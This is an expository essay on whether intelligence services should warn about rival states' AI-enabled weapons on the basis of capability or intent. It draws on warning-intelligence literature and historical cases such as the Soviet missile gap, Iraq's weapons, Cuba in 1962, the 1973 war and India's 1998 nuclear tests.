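# Capability-based and intent-based warning of AI-enabled weapons

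## What does it mean to warn from capability rather than intent?

Warning intelligence is the work of watching foreign states for signs of attack, political collapse or new weapons, and alerting a government's leaders early enough for them to respond. Analysts can start from what a rival is able to do, which is capability-based warning, or from what its leaders plan to do, which is intent-based warning. Most intelligence services use both. For a tank division, the two approaches usually lead to similar conclusions, because tanks have few peaceful uses. Advanced AI has many, so an analyst can know a lot about what a rival could do with it but almost nothing about what the rival intends.

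Suppose a rival state's leading laboratory releases a new AI model. Within a few months, chemists and biologists across that country are finishing in weeks projects that used to take a year. They publish on vaccines, enzymes and battery materials. Satellites, intercepted messages and human sources show no signs of a weapons effort, such as officers moving into biology institutes, odd equipment orders or a new test range. Two analysts in a neighboring capital each write a page for their minister.

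The capability-based analyst reports that the rival could now develop a new chemical or biological weapon faster, and with fewer people, than it could last year. She adds that the lack of a visible program is little reassurance, because weapons work done on the same computers as the vaccine work might be hard to detect from outside. The intent-based analyst reports that nobody has found evidence of a decision to build such a weapon, that every known use of the model is civilian, and that the rival's aims appear unchanged. He lists the discoveries that would change his mind. Both reports can be accurate and still leave the minister with quite different impressions of the danger.

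Medical and weapons knowledge overlap. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

### The basic terms

A warning is a judgment that a threat may be forming, passed to decision makers in time for them to act. Drawing on thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, Grabo (1987) argued in *Warning Intelligence* that a warning known only to analysts is useless, and that the leader must receive it, know that he has received it, and trust it enough to act. Beyond this core, the profession agrees on little. Proctor (2024) reviewed the American literature in *The Warning Renaissance* and found that writers variously treat warning as a set of measures against surprise, a message, or a habit of mind that attends to what is possible rather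 than what is most likely. Under the last view, an analyst could warn about the rival in the story even while thinking it probably has no weapons program.

A capability is a course of action that a state is able to carry out, whether or not it wants to. An intention is what the state's leaders plan or would choose to do, and it can change faster than a capability can. Smith, in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper from the early years of the CIA, kept the statement of what a nation can do apart from the prediction of what it will do. Prediction, he thought, rests on knowledge and judgment but also on divination and luck. (The armed forces had already built a whole doctrine of enemy capabilities on this separation.)

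Analysts usually define a threat as a capability combined with hostile intent. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two historians of warning whom Proctor quotes, call this a truism of military intelligence. So far as anyone knows, the rival's AI model meets only the first condition. Much of the disagreement over AI and warning is about whether capability alone is enough to justify a warning.

The intent-based analyst waits for program indicators, which are evidence of a specific weapons effort, such as dedicated staff, procurement, testing or production. American analysts began compiling lists of indicators in the late 1940s, around the time of the Berlin blockade, and the technique remains central to the field. According to Proctor, writers on the subject largely agree that a good indicator should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. An AI model that speeds up all of chemistry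 is far from unique to weapons programs, since a state that wanted only medicines would build it too. A munitions range for biological agents is a much more distinctive sign of a weapons program.

A standing warning stays in force as long as a condition holds, without any new hostile act. Ordinary warnings lapse when the crisis passes and troops withdraw. A standing warning based on a rival's AI would last as long as the rival kept the AI, which could well be permanently. The nearest official term is "enduring warning issues", from the US Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), a directive that requires defense intelligence to warn of both foreign capabilities and intent. These issues are well-defined, longstanding potential threats, usually with a military plan attached. The directive also recognizes "emerging warning concerns", which are newly identified and get temporary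 attention, and which officials may later move to the enduring list. A rival's new research model would presumably start as an emerging concern, and the dispute can be framed as whether officials should ever move it to the enduring list.

Warning can fail through false alarms, which warn of threats that do not exist, or through misses, which are failures to warn of real ones. One author in Proctor's review thinks that governments forgive false alarms far more easily than misses. Others reply that either error can do damage, and that repeated false alarms dull everyone's reactions. The two errors can also be hard to tell apart. Grabo describes how Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War. The warnings that reached the Dutch were correct when their sources gave them, but they looked false when nothing happened, and neither the French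 nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the real attack on May 10, 1940.

A standing warning is even harder to score because it has no date on which anyone could check it. The score also depends on what the analyst claimed. If her capability-based warning was only that a rival could build a weapon faster, the absence of a program does not make her wrong. But a minister who took her warning to mean that a weapon was coming would see a false alarm, even though she did not quite say that.

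### Strategic and tactical warning

Analysts also sort warnings by how much time they leave. Strategic warning comes months or years ahead, early enough for a government to change its plans, defenses or diplomacy. Gentry and Gordon set its horizon at six months to two years. Tactical warning comes hours or days ahead, when the attack is imminent or already under way. According to Grabo, it leaves decision makers virtually no time to move forces or settle on a policy.

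Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, strategic warning came first and tactical warning followed. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts that American and British intelligence services gave their governments strategic warning three months in advance. Russian units then massed near the border, and on February 19, days before the first bombardment, they set up field hospitals there, which provided tactical warning. Germany and France were still caught off guard because they did not believe that Vladimir Putin seriously intended to invade.

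Separating strategic from tactical warning by time leaves out a disagreement about what strategic warning covers, which bears directly on AI. In her older handbook, Grabo defined strategic warning as an assessment that the enemy has decided, or probably has decided, to use force. Under that definition, the capability-based analyst in the opening case has no strategic warning to give, since she knows of no decision. Davis (2003), a CIA veteran writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, defined it more broadly to include changes in the likelihood of a strike and in an enemy's means of inflicting damage, well before specific indicators appear. A model that makes a new weapon quicker to develop fits that description closely. But Davis classed the discovery of a particular "menacing weapons breakthrough" as tactical warning, however early it came, because he separated the two by how specific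 the danger is rather than how near it is.

Davis compared strategic warning to protecting a house. An owner who cannot know when a burglar will come can still install lights, locks and an alarm. The owner pays for them without ever being sure that anyone meant to break in, and the rest of the household may think the money was wasted. This comparison presents acting on capability alone as favorably as possible, partly because an owner can install a door lock without accusing anyone or harming the neighbors.

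None of these definitions is generally accepted. Proctor would drop the words "strategic" and "tactical" from common use. Copple attended a US military planning session where officers spent more than ninety minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning", a clear sign that war is coming, and ended up disagreeing more than when they began. They were discussing conventional war, where the signs include troop trains and hospital tents. A weapons design on a server is likely to produce fewer signs.

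### Two candidate signals

"The rival has powerful AI" can mean two different things, and a government might reasonably treat only one of them as grounds for a standing warning.

General AI research capability is the ability of a state's AI systems and developers to speed up science and engineering across many fields. It comes in degrees, and outsiders can partly track it through publications and products. The model in the opening case is an example.

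A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government judges that severe misuse becomes possible. Developers have set many of these thresholds for their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none of them Chinese. The American company Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments: if a model passes a set level of ability, for instance in biology that could help create dangerous weapons, the company commits to stricter safeguards.

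Crossing a threshold is therefore more closely linked to weapons than general research speed is, and it gives an analyst a definite event to report. It also has drawbacks as a signal between states. Developers designed thresholds to help them decide when to add safeguards, not to warn foreign governments. A rival's laboratory may have no published threshold, or may cross one in private, and the watching state then has to apply its own threshold to a model it cannot fully test. Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

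General AI capability and dangerous biological capability can develop separately. A laboratory might train a model that is excellent at science in general but keep most knowledge of dangerous pathogens out of it. Another might build a narrow biological tool that crosses a capability threshold even though the country's AI industry as a whole is mediocre.

### How a warning can feed the danger

Warnings cause governments to act, and rivals notice. This can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In the opening case, the neighbor might respond to the capability report by expanding its own research on biological defense, with its own AI. The rival's analysts would then see the neighbor speeding up work on pathogens for no stated hostile reason, and could write the same kind of report about it. Grabo saw this problem in older forms of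 crisis. She pointed out that an action that looks offensive may be a defensive response to something one's own side has done, and that analysts who do not know what their own government is doing will misread it.

The most extreme response to a warning is force, and the warning's timing determines what kind of attack it could support. A preventive attack is aimed at a threat that may arise later, while a pre-emptive attack answers one believed to be imminent. Grabo had pre-emption in mind when she cautioned that a large mobilization might deter an undecided enemy or provoke it into striking first. Smith judged the United States unlikely to launch a strictly preventive war on the Soviet Union because any foreseeable American government would find it politically and morally unthinkable. A warning based on AI capability alone contains no evidence that a threat is imminent, so an attack launched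 in response would be preventive.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Warning analysts encountered this problem earlier in cyber operations. Mark Lowenthal, another writer in Proctor's review, observed that intentions in cyberspace are no more or less opaque than before, but that the issue of capabilities "has basically disappeared". AI may be causing a similar change in biology and chemistry, and evidence from the past few months suggests that the change is happening quickly.

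In his annual threat update on October 13, 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his remarks alongside results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled with the start-to-finish design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes.

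Findings of this kind become outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 experiment in which beginners did laboratory work with help from chatbots. The chatbots had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through hands-on practice, may not fully explain the disappointing results. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, so an estimate of a rival's capability based on the original experiment would have been out of date within about a year. Trained staff in a state laboratory are also a different case from beginners. Even a model's owner may be unsure what it will do, which *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) treats as the central problem in building safeguards for biology.

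Purpose is no easier to establish. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for research that "could have supported" the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company could read the conversations, and it blocked them. Intelligence services usually can't expect that kind of access to a rival's laboratories.

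## Why were analysts taught to estimate capabilities, and why did some depart from it?

Armies adopted capability-based estimating because guessing enemy generals' intentions had worked badly. American intelligence officers once had to estimate the enemy's mission and deduce from it what the enemy would do next. According to Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, the army changed its doctrine after the First World War because the old method relied too much on clairvoyance and came close to urging officers to guess the worst and stake everything on that guess. An instructor at the army's staff college liked to cite the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day during that war and issued three different orders, so even a correct estimate of his intentions could have been wrong within hours.

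The CIA borrowed the new doctrine from the armed forces, and Smith's paper on capabilities examined how well it suited a civilian agency. The paper first appeared in January 1956, in the second issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, an in-house CIA journal. Smith was a historian and deputy chairman of the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body that produced long studies of the Soviet bloc.

### The military doctrine

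The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined enemy capabilities as courses of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect one's own mission. Tank counts and road maps are only inputs to this estimate. The intelligence officer combines them with the weather, the terrain and the time available to determine, for example, that the enemy can attack across a certain river within a week. To adapt the definition for national use, Smith replaced the commander's mission with the security interests of the United States, though he admitted that these are much harder to state than a commander's orders. By this strict definition, a powerful AI model is a resource, while a capability would be something like producing a new nerve agent within a year.

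Strict military teachers held that an officer must not omit any important enemy capability, especially not because it seemed unlikely. Some went further and wanted commanders to prepare for every capability as if the enemy were sure to use it. Smith called this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever followed it. But he accepted the reasoning behind the doctrine. Officers could learn to estimate what an enemy can do, and get better at it, with much less guesswork than they would need to predict what it will do. They also knew of disasters that had followed when someone left out a capability, even after careful thought.

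Kehm, who wrote partly in reply to Smith, thought that people often misremembered the doctrine. The army's field manual also told the intelligence officer to say which capabilities the enemy was more likely to use, wherever there was evidence. The commander then had to test each of his own options against all the enemy's capabilities, not just the most dangerous one. Kehm recalled a successful officer who taught his men to pick whatever plan gave them the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm considered this a form of intentions analysis, because the planner had assumed that the enemy would use that capability. A government could make the same mistake with AI. If it learns that a rival could build an AI-enabled weapon and plans as though the rival will, it is guessing at the rival's intent without realizing it.

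### Gross and net capability

Officers usually stated a capability without considering what their own side might do to stop it. Smith called these capabilities "gross". One of his examples was that Communist China could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina, which left open whether the United States could prevent them from being supplied. A net capability is what a state could achieve against the opposition it would meet. Estimators were describing net capabilities when they wrote that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbors, or that Communist China could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces defended it.

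Gross and net capability can change separately. If the United States and the Soviet Union grow stronger in the same proportion, their gross capabilities rise but their net capabilities stay the same. If only the Soviet Union weakens, American net capability rises while American gross capability stays the same. Smith found that estimators often did not distinguish clearly between the two. One of his examples was a statement that Soviet forces had the capability of "overrunning continental Europe" in a fairly short time. A reader could not tell whether those forces could beat the Western armies or only had enough men and supplies to cover the ground if nobody resisted.

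Smith argued that leaders need net estimates, but analysts had trouble supplying them for a clash with the United States itself. Colleagues warned them not to "G-2 our own policy", G-2 being the army's term for its intelligence staff. These colleagues believed that choosing a response was the commander's job. They also said nobody could estimate net capability without knowing American war plans and running large war games, and the intelligence agencies could do neither. As a result, no national estimate explained how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would probably turn out. Smith thought the ban was overdone. He guessed that in four cases out of five, experienced officers with a general knowledge of the plans would do about as well as an elaborate war game. Leaders were getting net estimates anyway, even if they sometimes had to improvise them themselves.

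Kehm disliked the words "gross" and "net", which reminded him of General Motors' income and suggested a fixed quantity. He pointed out that the Soviets could do almost anything if unopposed, and that their net capabilities against opposition differed with each situation. He preferred to speak of "basic" capabilities, meaning the ability to produce things without much outside interference. An analyst could estimate how many hydrogen bombs the Soviets might have by 1959 while knowing little about American plans, but had to work with the American planners to estimate what the Soviets could achieve with those bombs.

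General AI research capability is a basic capability in Kehm's sense. The analyst who told her minister that the rival could now develop a biological weapon faster was reporting a gross capability. The net capability depends partly on how quickly her own country could detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine, perhaps with AI of its own, and the health ministry probably knows more about that than she does. The rival's net capability might hardly change if both countries' AI improves equally and AI helps defenders as much as attackers, but the second condition may not hold.

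### Why Smith left capabilities out

Any sizable country can do more things that would affect American security than any document could list. Smith therefore allowed national estimators to leave out capabilities that were unimportant or improbable. An action was unimportant if it would barely affect the United States. Calling an action improbable was a more serious step, and he gave three grounds for it. The action might serve none of the country's objectives, or conflict with them. It might go against the political, moral or psychological compulsions of the nation or its rulers. Or its consequences might be bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

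Smith wrote that Britain could certainly conquer Iceland and that American security interests would be at stake if it did. Estimators ignored the possibility because the conquest would serve no British objective they knew of, "at least in time of peace". (In wartime Britain had a reason, and its troops occupied Iceland in May 1940 to keep the Germans out.) Estimators would presumably have considered the possibility if a hostile country had the same forces. Any capability estimate short enough to use has almost certainly left out possibilities for similar reasons, so judgments about intent have already affected it, even if every sentence is about what a country can do.

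Smith knew that the filter was unreliable, because objectives change and a country can pursue several conflicting ones at once. Few people would have predicted that Tito, the Yugoslav leader, was psychologically capable of turning against Stalin, or that the United States was politically capable of giving up isolationism. So Smith advised estimators to count everything physically possible as a capability, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible".

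Smith also found that estimators hardly ever excluded an action solely because it would be terrible for the country taking it. A general war with the United States was highly improbable because it might be disastrous for the Soviet Union, but the stakes were too high for any estimate on the Soviet Union to omit it. By the same reasoning, an AI-designed pathogen might belong in an estimate even if the rival almost certainly does not want one. This partly supports the capability-based analyst, but including an action in an estimate is much weaker than warning about it. Smith wanted estimates to give leaders between two and half a dozen possible courses of action, with reasons for thinking each more or less likely. A warning adds the judgment that one of those courses may be turning into a threat.

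### Inferring intent from capability

Grabo thought warning needed both capability and intent. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she had written as a classified textbook in the early 1970s, she endorsed the capabilities rule for field commanders and cited the near disaster in Korea in 1950 as a result of ignoring it. But she argued that national leaders expect more. After a surprise, they want to know why nobody told them it was going to happen, and they rarely complain that analysts misjudged the enemy's capabilities.

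Grabo also rejected the common belief that analysts can measure capabilities accurately but can never judge intentions. Analysts often took years to establish the size and organization of a foreign army. Supplies were even harder to estimate, and analysts often just assumed that ammunition and fuel had moved forward with the troops. Intentions were sometimes clearer. For years, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to send enough supplies through Laos to keep its units in the South fighting, but they struggled to estimate how much got through. She added that analysts judge intentions all the time without saying so. If they go months without mentioning a possible Chinese attack on the islands in the Taiwan Strait, they have in effect judged that China does not intend one.

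Even so, Grabo told analysts to start with capability, because an extraordinary military build-up is often the best single evidence of intent. She reasoned that states do not ordinarily pay for a great build-up of combat power unless they expect to use it. In her 1987 monograph, she limited this claim to build-ups that are massive, sudden and larger than any legitimate defense requires, and she treated the political context as crucial for judging the adversary's intent.

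This inference works because mobilizing an army is costly, disruptive and hard to explain any other way. It works much less well for an AI model that has many civilian uses and can be kept running without calling up reservists.

### Singer's formula

Defense analysts often say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the saying to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as:

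Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer's version is more careful than the saying, because it concerns how threatening a state looks to others and treats both capability and intent as estimates. Since the two are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either is zero, as with an unarmed enemy or a well-armed friend. Singer was interested in disarmament and proposed reducing capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell.

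Suppose each factor has a score from 0 to 1, and perceived threat is their product. If a rival's capability is 0.8 and analysts can only place its intent between 0.01 and 0.5, the perceived threat could range from 0.008 to 0.4. Measuring capability more precisely would not narrow this fifty-fold range much. If a new AI model doubles the rival's capability from 0.4 to 0.8, the perceived threat also doubles, but it stays low if hostile intent is very unlikely.

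The formula also becomes harder to use when an analyst infers one factor from the other. An analyst who follows Grabo raises the estimate of intent because capability has grown, so a single build-up raises both factors in the product. This is reasonable if the build-up is evidence of hostile intent, but it counts the same fact twice if the rival built its AI to sell software.

### Fallacies about intentions

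In 1978 Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on the Soviet military, listed ten common fallacies in estimating and imputing Soviet intentions. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) revisits the list, which includes the argument that Soviet capabilities were larger than deterrence required. An analyst who reasons this way decides how many missiles are enough to deter an attack, and concludes that any beyond that number are for aggression. But Soviet planners may have had a different idea of how many were enough. Grabo's test of whether a build-up exceeds legitimate defensive needs is open to the same error, although she meant sudden preparations in a crisis rather than forces that grow over many years. The error would be even easier to make with AI, because there is no accepted figure for how much AI research a country needs for civilian purposes.

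Assumptions about intent can also distort the capability estimate. In *Political and Military Intention Estimation*, a review of why intelligence analysts succeed and fail, Stech (1980) described the fallacy "when in doubt, assume the worst". He argued that when analysts also assume that a rival intends to build up its future capabilities as far as it can, they overestimate those capabilities.

Garthoff's later history, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, described how this happened inside the American agencies. The agencies devoted nearly all their collection and analysis to capabilities, and analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than examined them. They leaned toward the most plausible worst case, believing that an overestimate would only add some extra safety. Garthoff's more serious criticism was that they almost never considered that Soviet forces might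 be partly a reaction to American ones. An American estimate could therefore lead to policies that increased the Soviet threat.

### The best case for each approach

The best argument for starting from capability is that capability usually changes slowly and outsiders can observe much of it. Building an army takes years, and satellites can photograph the bases. A leader can change plans overnight, lie about them, or lose power to someone with different plans. A government that needs five years to build a defense can't safely rely on what its rival wants today. AI weakens this argument, because models can improve within months and developers can keep them private. But defenses against a new weapon may still take years to build, so governments still have a good reason to look beyond a rival's present intentions.

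The best argument for considering intent is that capability can't distinguish an enemy from an ally with the same means. An American analyst who warned on capability alone would have had to warn about Britain. Kehm also thought a government's intentions were easier to judge than a single general's, because analysts could study its past actions, domestic politics and economic circumstances. He wanted every estimate to include a short paragraph on intentions that either gave the evidence or admitted there was no reliable evidence. But he thought relying on intentions alone would be worse than the existing doctrine, because analysts couldn't measure motives as precisely as physical facts and an enemy could deceive them.

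## Which kind of estimate has failed, and how?

Both approaches have produced serious mistakes. American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles around 1960 and Iraqi weapons in 2002, after filling gaps in the direct evidence with assumptions about what each country could build and what it wanted. American and Israeli services failed to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Arab attack of 1973 and India's nuclear tests in 1998, because they judged that a government would not do something it could do. The declassified estimates and official post-mortems also show that analysts rarely used one approach alone.

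### Overestimates: Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957, and American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many it would deploy. Many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, finished in August 1960, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the Soviet production rate. They could not identify any troops training with ICBMs or any operational launch site outside the test range. They therefore reasoned from Soviet strategic ideas, production practices, and what Soviet planners might hope to achieve with a given number of missiles. They also calculated how many missiles a first salvo against American bomber bases would need, but the answer varied too much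 with the assumptions to be useful.

The forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from 50 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In September 1961 the U.S. intelligence community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply cut the estimate because of new information, much of it from the first photographic satellites. The table gives numbers of ICBM launchers.

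| Agency | 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | September 1961 estimate for 1961 | 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | about 50 | 700 | about 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |

Later histories usually put the real number in 1961 at about four.

The agencies' explanation in September 1961 was that the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. So an estimate that the Soviet Union could build 150 missiles by mid-1961 may well have been correct. The forecast that it would build them rested on an assumption about intent, that the Soviets had strong incentives to build a large force. Air Force intelligence, which believed that Soviet rulers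 would seek outright military superiority, assumed the most ambitious intentions and forecast the most missiles.

The Army's intelligence chief objected in 1960 that the absence of launch sites and training was itself evidence. He thought that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. The Army and Navy forecast was also too high, but it was the closest of the three.

The agencies did much better on medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, where the new information supported their earlier figure of roughly 250 to 300 launchers. They also had firmer evidence on bombers. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex that June that they could estimate bomber numbers mainly from production data and known units. Even that method had misled them after a Soviet air display in 1955, when what seem to have been the same 10 bombers flew past several times in different formations. According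 to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers counted at least 20 bombers, analysts could infer from this a total fleet of up to 40, and a series of overestimates followed.

In 2002 the gaps in the evidence on Iraq were just as large. The U.S. intelligence community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence of an attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical stockpile. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the official American post-mortem, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been right about little except the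 range of Iraq's missiles.

The mistake grew out of an earlier one in the opposite direction. In November 1990 analysts had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program in Iraq, so they thought it unlikely to have a weapon before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large program that they had missed while waiting for program indicators. From then on, a lack of evidence did little to reassure them. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether that period had already begun. In 1999 the agencies told Congress that they had no direct evidence of rebuilding but regarded it as likely "given its past behavior" (reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*).

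Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, so the WMD Commission did not blame analysts for starting from that history. It criticized them for letting a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption, until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. The clearest example was their treatment of Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies argued that the tubes could serve as rotors in centrifuges for enriching uranium, and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. But the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost no fact could have counted against their theory.

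The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It agreed with Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and it noticed that Iraq was buying them in very large quantities and with unusually little secrecy. The bureau still believed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but it refused to infer a full program from that or to give a timetable for work it could not see. This may be the most useful example in the record, because the dissenters assumed hostile intent and still avoided the mistake. An AI model that helps chemists would easily meet the standard the majority applied to the tubes, since someone could always use it for weapons work.

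Reasoning from capability was only part of what went wrong in Iraq. Nearly all the information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts gave his claims too much weight because the claims matched their existing beliefs, but an intelligence service that looked only at intentions could also have believed him.

### Misses: Cuba, Israel and India

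On September 19, 1962, American analysts acknowledged in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. They thought this unlikely because it would break with Soviet practice and show far more willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown before. Analysts had dismissed the prospect of Soviet bases in Cuba for much the same reason in an earlier estimate on the Caribbean, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes. This was one of Smith's grounds for leaving a capability out: the consequences would outweigh the benefits. On October 14, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

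Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimate, explained the error in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). With no direct evidence, he wrote, analysts had turned to indirect signs of what the Soviets intended: Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and Moscow must have known that Americans were furious about a communist Cuba. Kent thought that at most three of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba should have made analysts reconsider, and none of those arrived before the estimate was finished. He concluded that the analysts had gone wrong because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

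Kent took some comfort from the outcome, because the United States reacted as his analysts had expected and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had to withdraw the missiles. But an intelligence service that can foresee only sensible decisions will miss some of the most dangerous ones. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique of Kent's defense, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) concluded that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

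John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected the truth because he reasoned that the Soviets would not install so many anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba unless they had something more valuable to protect there. Grabo later recommended this kind of inference from capability to intent. Kent's board concluded from the same build-up that the Soviets intended to defend Fidel Castro's government.

Kent also defended the decision not to issue a worst-case estimate, which would have listed everything harmful the Soviets could do and predicted that they might do it all. He thought readers would either stop paying attention or be frightened into a drastically wrong policy. His argument is a serious objection to any warning based on capability alone, though he could have warned about missiles in Cuba without predicting everything else.

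In October 1973, Israeli intelligence misjudged intent because of a judgment about capability. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, used the term "the conception" for the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt still lacked that air power, so analysts concluded that it did not intend to attack. They explained the unprecedented forces on Israel's borders as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria.

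The flaw was the assumption that Egypt would fight only if it could win. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, could restore Arab prestige or draw the great powers into a settlement even if his army lost. American analysts had seen this possibility. *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, Ford and Nyren, 2013) describes a May 1973 estimate that concluded that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences. In late September, a CIA source also reported a Syrian plan for an assault by at least four divisions. Yet on October 4, American agencies still wrote that major fighting was unlikely in the immediate future.

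Recent success made the Israeli analysts more confident. In May they had correctly called a similar Egyptian build-up an exercise, although some senior officers disagreed, as The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* recounts. On the day before the war, most of the analysts still believed that the October build-up was an exercise.

The director of military intelligence had also promised to give enough warning of an all-out attack for Israel to call up its reserves. The army relied on this promise so heavily that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone after a surprise attack. At about 4:30 a.m. on October 6, the director reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. that day, but it began at about 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended two call-ups, both of which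 would have been responses to capability. The first was a partial call-up at the start of that week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to the enemy forces facing them. The second was a much larger one on October 5, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that analysts have to choose between alternatives, and that the conception was an ordinary, flexible working assumption rather than a dogma. That may be fair to the analysts, but it does much less to excuse the promise of warning, because the army had planned as if a sensible assumption could not be wrong.

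India's capability was not in doubt before its tests of May 1998, because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and specialists had known since then that it could test again at any time. In late 1995, according to documents edited by Burr (2013), American analysts found signs of test preparations in satellite photographs that were "as clear as mud". American diplomats protested. Best (1998) wrote in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a review for Congress, that many observers credited the protest with stopping the test, but that the protest may also have taught India what American satellites could see.

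In March 1998 a new Indian government took office under the Bharatiya Janata Party, whose manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Indian leaders told American officials that they were unlikely to do anything hasty and that a full review of security policy was under way. Meanwhile, they told few people about the plans and avoided preparations that satellites could easily detect. The nuclear tests on May 11 surprised American agencies.

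Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, blamed a shared assumption that the BJP would behave as American politicians did. On that assumption, a party might promise nuclear weapons in a campaign but would reconsider in office once it saw the economic cost. Analysts knew of India's capability and had a published statement of intent, but they discounted the statement. They erred by substituting their own idea of what India ought to want for the evidence of what it did want, not by paying too much attention to intent. Reviews of the missed tests of 1974 and 1998 reached very similar findings, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, so the first review had evidently not fixed the problem.

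A standing warning that India could test a nuclear weapon would have been correct for 24 years, but it would not have given anyone a reason to look harder in May 1998. The election might have given them one. Jeremiah doubted that better intelligence would have let the United States stop the tests.

### The Rumsfeld Commission and the long warning about missiles

The closest precedent for a standing warning based on capability is the American debate over long-range missiles in the late 1990s. In 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated that no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire, in the next fifteen years, a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Congress doubted this and appointed a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense. In July 1998 the commissioners reported that North Korea and Iran could each have a missile able to hit the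 United States within about five years of deciding to build one, and Iraq within about ten. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

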